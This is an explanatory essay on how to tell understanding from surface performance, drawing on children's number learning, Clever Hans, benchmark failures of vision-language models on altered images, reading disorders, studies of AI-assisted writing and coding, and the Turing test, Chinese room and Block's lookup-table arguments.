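Reciting numbers can also be a practised routine. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) reports on 56 children aged two to four, recruited in the New York area. All but five could count to at least six, yet many of these children could not hand over five toys. They picked up a handful and, if the experimenter questioned it, usually insisted that the number was right.

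### What a correct count involves

Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel, in *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), listed five principles of counting:

- one-to-one: each thing gets exactly one number word;
- stable order: the words come in the same order every time;
- cardinal: the last word said gives the size of the whole set;
- abstraction: things of any sort can go into a count;
- order irrelevance: the count can start with any of the things.

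Anyone watching a child count can check whether she gives each toy one word and keeps the words in order. The cardinal principle, that the last word gives the number of toys in the group, is harder to check because it concerns what the count means. Karen Fuson found in the 1980s that some children whose counts sound the same as anyone else's apply the final "five" to the last toy they touched, not to the whole group.

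Gelman and Gallistel thought that children have an innate, wordless grasp of counting and use it to make sense of the number words they hear. They pointed to young children who count with a list of their own, such as "one, three, four, six", and always say it in the same order. Adults don't teach this list, so these children seem to be following a rule rather than copying. But this is weak evidence that the grasp is innate, because a child who has learnt a song with a wrong word also sings it the same way every time.

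### Asking for five ducks

In the Give-a-Number or Give-N task, which Karen Wynn made the standard test, the child hears a number and has to produce a set of that size. A recent version, in *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* (2026), uses ten rubber ducks and a blue plate as the pond. The experimenter asks the child to put one duck in the pond, then asks whether that is one duck and whether the child can count to make sure. If the child gets it right, the experimenter asks for two, and so on up to six. After a mistake, the experimenter asks for one fewer.

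Le Corre and colleagues credited a child with knowing "two" only if she handed over two toys at least two-thirds of the time when asked for two, and no more than half as often when asked for a different number. Without the second condition, a child who always handed over two toys would get credit for knowing the word.

Wynn found in 1990 that children learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time. A child who knows only "one" gives one toy when asked for "one" and an arbitrary larger number for any other word. She later learns "two", then "three". But every child in the study who knew "four" also knew the rest of the number words she could recite. Children reached this point at about three and a half on average, ranging from two years eleven months to four years. In a 1992 study that followed children over time, Wynn found that each step took four or five months, so a child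 spent about a year between knowing "one" and being able to count out any number in her list.

The order of the steps seems more dependable than the ages at which children reach them. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) report that researchers have found the same levels in children who speak Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. But Rousselle and Vossius (2021), in *Acquiring the Cardinal Knowledge of Number Words*, tested 213 Belgian children aged three to six and concluded that the learning takes far longer than Wynn assumed.

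Parents usually check a count by asking "How many are there?", but this question is a poor test. In Wynn's data, children who passed Give-N answered with the last word of their count about 70% of the time, compared with about 20% for those who failed, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The true ratio may be lower. In *How counting represents number*, Sarnecka and Carey (2008) tested 73 children aged two to four, and a high percentage of those who failed Give-N knew that the last word was the right answer to "how many?". Children hear this question often, and can learn to repeat the last word without understanding that it is the number of objects in the set.

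Suppose a girl aged three and a quarter does all of these tasks in one session:

| Task | What she does | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the numbers | Reaches ten | A memorised list |
| Count a row of seven ducks | Counts them correctly | The list, and one word for each duck |
| Say how many there are | Says seven | The cardinal principle, or a habit of repeating the last word |
| Put two ducks in the pond | Picks up two without counting | The meaning of "two" |
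| Put five ducks in the pond | Grabs seven | Counting ducks out and stopping at five |
| Count them to make sure | Counts seven correctly | The list, and one word for each duck |
| Fix it so that there are five | Adds another duck | Knowing that seven is too many |

Her first three answers would persuade most parents that she can count. The last is the most revealing because she has already counted the ducks correctly and does not have to count while picking them up. If she took "seven" to be the number of ducks in the pond, she would presumably take some out. Le Corre and colleagues analysed what children did after giving the wrong number and then counting it correctly. Seven of the ten children who otherwise passed Give-N always changed the set in the right direction. Of the nineteen who failed, eleven never did. Wynn saw some children change the count instead, pointing at three toys and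 saying "one, two, five".

### Missing knowledge or a hard test?

Gelman thought these children understood the cardinal principle but that the tasks made it hard for them to show it. If an adult asks "So how many are there?" just after a child has counted aloud, the child may suspect a mistake and count again. In Give-N, a child has to remember the number, pick up toys, keep count and stop in time. Even a child who says "one, two, five" may know she has made a mistake and be trying to get out of an awkward situation.

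In 1993 Gelman tried an easier task. She showed children cards with one to seven stickers on them, asked "What's on this card?", and helped them count when they needed it. Between 70% and 90% of the young three-year-olds gave a nearly correct count and a matching total on at least half the cards. So did 60% of the two-and-a-half-year-olds on sets of up to five. In other studies by Gelman and her colleagues, three-year-olds could often tell when a puppet had counted wrongly.

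Passing on half the cards is a lenient standard. A child who said "One, two, three. That's two bears" on every other card would meet it, although she plainly does not understand what her count is for. Gelman also did not give the children Wynn's Give-N test, so some of them might have passed it. Le Corre and colleagues therefore gave 50 children both tasks. On sets of four to eight stickers, children who passed Give-N followed a correct count with a matching total 99% of the time. Children who knew only "one" never did, and those who also knew "two" did so 6% of the time. A second experiment, with a counting puppet, had mostly similar results, in that children who failed Give-N also failed to judge the puppet's counting.

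I think this supports Wynn, at least for the less advanced children. If the labour of collecting toys had been hiding their knowledge, that knowledge should have appeared when they only had to count stickers or watch a puppet. But the percentages rest on very few children, because most of those who failed Give-N rarely produced both a count and a total. Only three who knew "one" and four who knew "two" contributed to the figures for large sets. Gelman also seems to be right about some of the more advanced children. Those who knew "three" or "four" gave a matching total 68% of the time on large sets, and about a third of them did so consistently for both large and small sets, so Give-N probably underrates these children.

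Fuson's work suggests that the two sides may be arguing about slightly different knowledge. According to Baroody and Lai (2022), in *The development and assessment of counting-based cardinal number concepts*, she distinguished getting from a count to a total ("one, two, three, so there are three") from getting from a total to a count ("I need three, so I must stop at three"). She argued that the second, which Give-N requires for larger numbers, is the more advanced concept. If she is right, a child could have the cardinal principle as Gelman and Gallistel stated it and still fail Give-N because they lack this second concept, not just because they lack dexterity.

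### Children who pass and still do not know that six is one more than five

Children who pass Give-N can lack basic knowledge of numbers. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who could count out sets correctly by Wynn's criteria. Many did not know which of two numbers in their own counting list was larger, or that each number in the list is one more than the one before. To test the latter, researchers often tell a child that a box holds five toys, add another, and ask whether there are now six or seven. Children did better on these questions if they could count higher and were better at estimating the size of a set.

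Sarnecka and Carey had concluded from similar tests that only children who pass Give-N understand that the next number word means one more. The two findings are compatible, since passing Give-N seems to come before this understanding but does not guarantee it.

Other results suggest that children come to understand counting one part at a time. Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets of individuals*, report that children master the counting principles about six months before they can estimate the size of sets larger than four without counting. Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that children who understand how counting produces a set are better at laying out a row that exactly matches another row, but still make mistakes. Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*,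 argues that children first learn counting as a blind procedure and work out its logic years later.

This makes it hard to say when a child comes to understand number. She may know what "two" means at three, count out nine ducks at four, and only later see that adding one more duck must make ten. Counting out nine ducks correctly is good evidence that she can use counting to make a set, but much weaker evidence that she knows how the numbers are related.

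### A horse that stopped at the right number

A child who counts aloud in front of an adult might be watching the adult's face for cues. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025), a study of deaf and hearing children, the experimenter looked away whenever a child counted fish into a bowl, so that the child could not rely on her for cues. Psychologists have been wary of such cues since the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintentional movements.

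Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, spent years teaching arithmetic to a horse known as Clever Hans. If someone asked Hans for three plus two, he tapped a hoof five times and stopped. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. He held up number cards, sometimes where the questioner could see them and sometimes where only Hans could. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the number and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. To test sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans failed again. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

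Pfungst next watched the people asking the questions. After each question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and when the taps reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads rose almost invisibly. None of them knew they were doing it. To check that this was the signal, Pfungst leaned forward without asking anything. Hans began to tap, and stopped when Pfungst straightened up. In his account published in 1907, Pfungst also describes taking the horse's place. He asked people to think of a number, tapped, and usually stopped at the right number by watching their heads.

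Hans tapped the correct count, but the questioner had done the counting. More of the usual demonstrations would have produced more correct answers without revealing this, because the questioner would have known the answer each time. Pfungst discovered it by separating what Hans could work out from what the questioner knew, the two possible sources of the number.

### Five-legged dogs

Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures, raise a similar problem. If a model is shown a photograph of a dog and gives the number of legs as four, the answer may come from the photograph or from the many texts and pictures in which dogs have four legs. To separate the two sources, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five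 leading models of the time how many legs each animal had.

All five models answered every question correctly about ordinary pictures of animals, logos, flags and similar subjects, but their average accuracy was 2% on the animals with an extra leg. They also usually failed when asked simply whether the animal had four legs. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image barely helped. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including car logos with an extra ring and chessboards with a missing row, about three-quarters of the answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted for a model that ignored the change.

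Poor vision alone does not explain the models' failures. Vo and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on the parts of vision-language models that process the image. The probes gave the right number of legs 95% of the time, so the extra leg left a trace early in the network that the models' answers did not reflect. People also made mistakes on these pictures, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

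Newer models do better, but the problem remains. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of realistic pictures that differ only in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. On multiple-choice questions, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, so individuals must have done somewhat worse. Of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number for that subject. The models overlooked a missing part far more often than an added one.

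Anthropic's Sonnet 5, one of the newer models, scored 96.9% on the ordinary pictures and 47.5% on the altered ones. A model that counts carefully will nearly always get an ordinary picture right, but so will one that recognises a rabbit and recalls how many ears rabbits have. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer on an ordinary picture is therefore close to 1, and the score of 96.9% is little evidence that the model counts. A model that only recalls will get the altered pictures wrong, so a correct answer on one of those is much better evidence that the model has used the image.

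By that measure, many of these models use the image some of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues found that warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy on altered pictures by about four points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by a similar amount. They switched off step-by-step reasoning for most tests, but switching it on for four models added 3.8 points on average. They did not test the strongest models available by autumn 2026, which may well do better.

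The models were also much better with small numbers. On altered pictures, their accuracy fell from 69% when there were two of the parts in question to 20% when there were seven or more. Adults and children can take in two or three things at a glance but have to count larger sets. A model's correct answer for a cat with two tails may therefore be weak evidence that it can count, even if it got the answer from the picture.

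### Asking an image generator for five apples

Asking an image generator for a picture of five apples is much like Give-N, because the generator has to produce a set of the right size. Many generators start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the whole picture until it fits the text. This procedure doesn't require them to place one apple at a time and keep a running total. In 2024 Ivana Kajić and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that even the best generators reliably produced the exact number of objects only when that number was small. Accuracy fell quickly with each additional object, and it also depended a good deal on how the request was worded.

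Image generators have improved since. On GenEval's counting requests, which are for two to four objects, the 2023 model Stable Diffusion XL produced the right number about 39% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 85% of the time in 2025. But children can often give two to four objects correctly in Give-N without counting, so even a perfect score would not show whether a generator could produce nine.

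As with the dogs, a generator may draw the right number more because the subject is familiar than because the prompt asked for it. Any generator that has learnt what an Audi looks like will put four rings on the front, whether or not it can control how many it draws. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Generators can sometimes make such changes, and Alzahrani and colleagues used one to produce their altered animals. But they checked every pair of pictures by hand and had the generator redo the ones that failed. The accuracy of the finished set therefore partly reflects people's counting, just as Clever Hans depended on a person to decide which number was the right place to stop.

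## Writing and repeating words without understanding them

In October 1887 a retired textile merchant in Paris found that he could no longer read words, although he could still write, talk and recognise the people and things around him. The neurologist Jules Dejerine published his case in 1892, after the man had died. Bastian's 1897 lectures, *Some Problems in Connexion with Aphasia and Other Speech Defects*, include Dejerine's summary in English. The merchant, an intelligent and cultured man of 68, could write whole pages correctly, from dictation or in his own words. He could not read letters, words or music, but he could read numbers and calculate with them. Neurologists call his condition alexia without agraphia, the loss of reading without the loss of writing.

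He wrote well when he had something to say but poorly when he copied from a page. This makes him nearly the opposite of the patients who could copy a duck but could not draw one when given its name.

Such cases are rare, but doctors still see them. *‘I Can See Letters but Cannot Read Sentences’* (Gnieber, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66-year-old woman who came to a British hospital because she had suddenly lost the ability to read. She could recognise single letters and write full, grammatical sentences, but moments later she could not read what she had written. She spoke fluently and understood what people said to her. A scan showed a stroke towards the back of the left side of her brain.

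### Why the writing survives

Dejerine's explanation depends on how print reaches the brain's language areas, which in most people are on the left. The right half of what a person sees goes to the left side of the brain, and the left half goes to the right side. The merchant's first stroke had damaged the visual areas on the left, so he saw poorly to his right. He still saw print to his left, but that information arrived on the right side of the brain and had to cross to the left through the rear end of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two sides. The stroke had damaged this crossing too, so he saw the letters but could not connect them with words. Writing takes another route, from the language areas to those that control the hand, and the stroke had spared it.

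A later stroke supported this account. It damaged the left angular gyrus, where Dejerine thought the brain stored visual images of letters, and the merchant could no longer write. Carranza-Rentería and Swerdloff (2024), in *Clinicoradiological Features of Alexia Without Agraphia*, compare him with a patient Dejerine described in 1891. That man's damage included the angular gyrus from the start, and he could neither read nor write anything except his own name.

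Neurologists have since revised part of the explanation of why these patients cannot read. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, the damaged region includes an area that specialises in processing strings of letters, rather than only passing visual information to the language areas. The revised explanation is still compatible with the patients knowing what they write.

There is good evidence that patients who can write but not read know what they are writing. Bastian also describes a man of 35, a patient of Jean-Martin Charcot, who wrote out business instructions after a stroke. He thought he had forgotten something, asked to see the letter, and found he could not read it. He could hardly have suspected that something was missing unless he knew what he had meant to say. He told Charcot that he wrote as if his eyes were shut. After writing his name, he said he knew perfectly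 well what it was but could no longer read it. He could work out a written word by tracing its letters with a finger, and if someone guided his hand to write a word while his eyes were closed, he named it at once.

Reading the words aloud to the patient is a simpler test. In November 1888, the physician William Osler saw a man in Philadelphia who could not recognise "Cleveland" and "Harrison", the names of that year's presidential candidates, at the top of a newspaper column. When someone read the names to him, he said "I know all about them" and began making shrewd remarks. Hearing the names would not have helped if he had lost his knowledge of the candidates.

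These writers are like C.K., who could not recognise his own drawings. If a stroke has cut the route from sight to language, a writer cannot read his own sentence whether or not he understood it when he wrote it, so his failure is almost no evidence about his understanding (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). When a language model fails questions about its own text, we should also check whether something other than a lack of understanding could explain the failure.

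### Repeating "violin"

Other patients can say words correctly but have lost their meaning. Landin-Romero, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *An update on semantic dementia*, report that people with semantic dementia can repeat a word such as "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what it means. Asking them to define the word reveals the problem, but someone who knows what a violin is might also fail to define it because he cannot find the words. The loss in these patients goes beyond words, however, as their drawings also suggest. Even early in the disease, they do badly on tests of how to use objects, which need no speech.

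Their reading aloud also suffers. They pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "hint", which follows the usual spelling rules. Only someone who remembers the word will know that it is an exception. A list of regular words would not show this problem.

Repetition can survive even more extensive damage. In 1968 the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a woman with carbon monoxide poisoning. Whitaker explains in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization* that the poisoning had destroyed much of her cortex on both sides but spared the main speech areas and the fibres between them. She never started a conversation, answered a question or showed that she understood what people said. Yet she repeated their words with normal pronunciation, and if someone began a song or proverb, she finished it. When someone said "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies".

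Anyone who heard only that exchange might have thought her witty. Her lack of understanding showed when people asked her ordinary questions that she couldn't answer with a familiar phrase. She even learnt songs from the radio that were written after she fell ill. Someone who knew her old repertoire might have thought she had composed them herself, but she was repeating what she had recently heard.

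She probably understood something, since she at least had to recognise a proverb to finish it. Geschwind (1974) thought the most important lesson of her case was that language comprehension is not a single ability, because she could complete common phrases and make some other distinctions but not others.

A stroke can have a similar effect. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a man of 58 who repeated whole sentences fluently but could not follow simple commands. A command is a useful test because the patient can show he understands it without speaking. Language models complete familiar phrases too, but they also answer ordinary questions and follow instructions, so the comparison with these patients is weak.

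### Children who read more than they understand

Hyperlexic children read words aloud far better than would be expected from their understanding of language. Many are autistic, and some teach themselves to read before they can hold much of a conversation. In 2004, Peter Turkeltaub and colleagues studied a nine-year-old boy who read words about six years ahead of his age.

Researchers usually reveal the gap between reading words and understanding them by having a child read a short passage aloud and then asking questions about it. Kate Nation and colleagues did this in 2006 with 41 autistic children, some of whom could not read. The group's average scores for reading words and passages accurately were in the normal range, but its average comprehension score was well below it. Of the children who could read, about two-thirds scored at least one standard deviation below average on comprehension,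 roughly the bottom sixth for their age. Only some of them were hyperlexic, with accurate reading and very poor comprehension. A child may also miss a question because he has forgotten the passage or has trouble putting an answer into words.

In 1983, Uta Frith and Margaret Snowling had found a way to avoid that problem. They asked autistic children to read aloud sentences containing words such as "tear", which is pronounced differently when it means a drop from the eye than when it means a rip. A child who understood the sentence could show it just by reading aloud. The children often used the more common pronunciation whatever the sentence was about.

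Hyperlexic reading differs from echoing because the child does not need to have heard the words before. Many hyperlexic children can read invented words such as "plood" because they have learnt how letters correspond to sounds, which is enough to read most text aloud. Correct performance on new material can therefore be weak evidence of understanding if a rule that ignores meaning would give the same result.

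### Essays and code that a model wrote

These patients and children produced the words themselves, but someone who hands in a model's work may have produced little of it. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written without help. The groups were small, and quoting tests memory more than understanding.

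In a later experiment with a better test, described in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each person solved one alone, solved another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers ran a set of tests on the solutions and sent back any that failed, so the finished programs all met the same standard. They did not tell the participants about the later test of their understanding.

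They then planted errors in each program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or making a number one too high. Participants had to find the errors by reading, without running the program or looking anything up. For the third task, they searched a correct solution that the researchers had prepared and then altered. The times below are estimates that allow for differences between people and tasks:

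| Program | Planted errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood their own code best, but they did much better on code they had written with the model than on code they had never seen. Writing prompts, checking the answers and combining them evidently taught them something. They had also spent about 15 minutes on the problem, which would help even if they had paid little attention to the code.

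The disadvantage of using the model was modest. Each of these programs contained four errors, so the gap between 88.5% and 80% is about a third of an error per person. The difference in time was only just statistically significant. Participants finished the programming itself in about 15 minutes with the model and 25 minutes without it, so on these small tasks they saved far more time than they lost. But those who used more of the model's code, and pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find the errors. Ten participants admitted checking the model's code only superficially.

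Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may partly measure memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the code written with the model. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus sign without working out what the line does. The chat model was also fairly small and often got one of the tasks wrong at first, which gave people a reason to study its code. With a stronger model, they might have had less to do and understood the result less well.

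The participants were only partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding before searching for errors, 18 rated it the same for both programs, 12 rated it higher for their own code and 3 rated it higher for the model's.

Even a program that a student wrote unaided is imperfect evidence that the student understands it. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Teemu Lehtinen and colleagues asked students in an online course to explain programs they had just submitted, and about a third struggled. Answering such questions correctly was also more closely related to how well students did in the course than submitting a correct program was.

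### The part the writer did not work out

A person may understand every word a model supplied and still have missed something. Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, imagines an author who has claimed that a mechanism explains why a result recurred, although her evidence shows only that it recurred. To correct the sentence herself, she would ask what the mechanism is supposed to explain and go back to reports in her notes. In some, the result stayed the same after the procedure changed. In another, the process continued but the result changed. Trying to say what these reports have in common might give her the idea that the process adjusts to new conditions and keeps the result stable within certain limits.

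Suppose a model instead gives her a sentence saying that the result recurred and that the evidence does not establish the mechanism. The sentence is correct, she sees why, and it is enough for the next step of her argument. She accepts it and moves on, and never has the idea about adjustment.

Wang's case is invented, and nobody knows how often real writers lose an idea in this way. Working through the notes might have led nowhere, and the writer might have used the time saved to find a better idea elsewhere. A colleague could have suggested the same sentence. Wang replies that a model can offer a suggestion whenever the writer has difficulty, so each accepted answer shapes what the writer asks next. If this is right, asking the writer about the finished text will not reveal the loss, because the writer can answer every question.

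Proposed edits that change a sentence's meaning can show that a writer has kept only the wording. Wang suggests changing the model's sentence to "It remains unclear whether the outcome recurred". An author who understands the original will object, because the outcome did recur and her next step depends on it, but an author who doesn't understand it may accept the change as another cautious phrase.

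### Why teachers trusted essays

An essay question gives no list of answers to choose from, so the pupil has to decide what is relevant, put it in order and explain how one point leads to the next. If she doesn't understand the topic, her essay usually shows it. She could copy from a book, but its author was answering a different question, so the borrowed passages seldom fitted together. She could also get a clever sister or someone else to write the essay, but this required money or favours, and most pupils did not do it. A teacher who read a coherent essay that answered the question could reasonably assume that its writer understood the topic and was probably the pupil.

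Only the second assumption has become less reliable for work done at home. For little or no money, a language model can write an essay that fits the exact question, including the connecting passages that used to be hard to copy from elsewhere. A good essay written at home is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be, while essays written under supervision keep most of their value as evidence.

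Teachers also set essays because the effort of writing one helps pupils understand the topic. A good essay is now weaker evidence that the pupil made that effort.

A teacher can still test whether a pupil understands an essay written at home, much as Oertel and colleagues tested programmers on their code. The teacher can change a sentence so that the argument no longer works, then ask the pupil to find the mistake and explain it. Passing is good evidence that the pupil understands the argument, but not that the pupil wrote the essay, because a pupil who has carefully studied a language model's essay may also pass.

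## Imagined machines that converse without understanding

The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested questioning a machine about the poems it writes, as a teacher might question a pupil to find out whether she understands her own essay. He was replying to *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the passage that Turing quotes, Jefferson says that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it has written the sonnet.

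In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Turing began with a man and a woman, then asked how well a machine would do in place of one of them. Turing noted that if the machine plays alone, the game is much like an oral examination used to discover whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

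In Turing's imagined examination, the machine's sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

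The line is Shakespeare's, so the machine could have copied its sonnet. Its answers would still be good evidence of understanding, because they draw on metre, on what people associate with winter, and on the difference between a typical case and an exception. A machine that only played a recording of the sonnet could not give those answers. Today an examiner should choose another poem, since language models have very probably trained on Turing's dialogue.

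An examination is less useful for finding out whether the machine feels anything. Turing replied that if only feelings count, we can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same is true of other people. In practice, he said, we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". His comparison is a little too hasty, because other people also have brains like ours. That similarity is a reason to credit them with feelings, and a computer lacks it.

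Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute games took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of person. But the interrogators also took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. Five minutes of small talk is a much easier test than the examination on the sonnet.

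### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a machine could pass any such examination without understanding a word. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story does not say so.

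Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to hand back certain symbols when he receives others, recognizing them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

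The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argues that a program deals only with the form of symbols (syntax), while understanding requires them to mean something (semantics), and form alone cannot supply meaning. He intended this to apply to every program, including language models. A person could in principle do a model's calculations by hand. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, which would take more than 6,000 years at one a second. Speed makes no difference to Searle's logic, but it does affect how far we should trust our intuition,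 because imagining a man leafing through a rulebook gives us a poor idea of a calculation that size.

According to the systems reply, the first premise is false. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his scrap paper, and proponents hold that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle answers that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

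Searle's first response assumes that a system inside him can't understand anything he doesn't. But a system and one running inside it don't always share other abilities and limits. A laptop can imitate a 1980s games console that can't store a number above 255 in one of its memory cells, although the laptop itself can handle much larger numbers. So Searle's head could contain an understanding of Chinese that isn't his. His critics still need a reason to think it does, and they can't just point to the correct answers, because the two sides disagree about whether correct answers are enough. But Searle also assumes what he has to prove when he claims that the Chinese subsystem knows nothing about hamburgers.

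The robot reply is that the program would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols had some connection with real hamburgers. Searle says this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, commenting in the same journal, objected that Searle had shown only that this was the wrong kind of connection. If symbols get their meaning from the right causal links with things, it may not matter that the man inside the robot is unaware of those links, just as people can see hamburgers without knowing anything about the optic nerve.

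Searle agrees that it would be rational to credit a robot with mental states if it behaved like a human in a wide range of situations and we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. But he also thinks that human brains, which do understand, run programs in the sense that what they do can be described as a program. So running a program doesn't prove that a thing lacks understanding. Searle's conclusion that a computer understands nothing also depends on computers lacking whatever physical powers let brains understand, and he says little about what these are.

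### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to think or reason at all. He looks for a counterexample, something that would have this capacity but no intelligence.

In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It can continue like this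 for an hour, whatever the interrogator says, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

If Block's machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His chess is brilliant, but the grandmasters think of every move. Clever Hans was exposed by questions whose answers nobody present knew. Neither those questions nor any others asked during the hour would expose Block's machine, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

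Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of twenty words is

20,000²⁰ = 2²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁶

That is about a million times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, so Block uses a smaller figure. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

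Block replies that the machine does not have to be buildable. If a definition of intelligence would count an unintelligent machine as intelligent, the definition is wrong, even if the machine could never exist.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long such a machine could keep going. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) assumes that people speak about 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so a minute of talk carries 1,000 bits. There are then about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different one-minute conversations. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, the limit is

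longest conversation in minutes = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 1,000

Doubling the storage therefore adds only 0.06 seconds of conversation. A store the size of the observable universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could keep up a conversation for 37 seconds, or 27 if signals had to cross the store in time for the reply. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density could do so for less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

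A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has room for 1.6 trillion bits. By the same formula, one of Block's tables of that size would run out after about eight words. A model that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

A language model might still be doing something shallow even if it doesn't use Block's table. Block himself suggests combining a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's, which would need far less storage than the full table. ELIZA looked for key words such as "father" and answered with a stock question about them, and it turned "you don't agree with me" into "why do you think that I don't agree with you?" A language model could likewise have memorised many common passages and learnt some surface patterns for joining them.

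In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a bolder argument from size that some of Searle's critics have made. They accept that a huge table would not understand, but say that no such table could exist. They argue that a compact program that passed the test would be different, because it could hardly pass with so little storage unless it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

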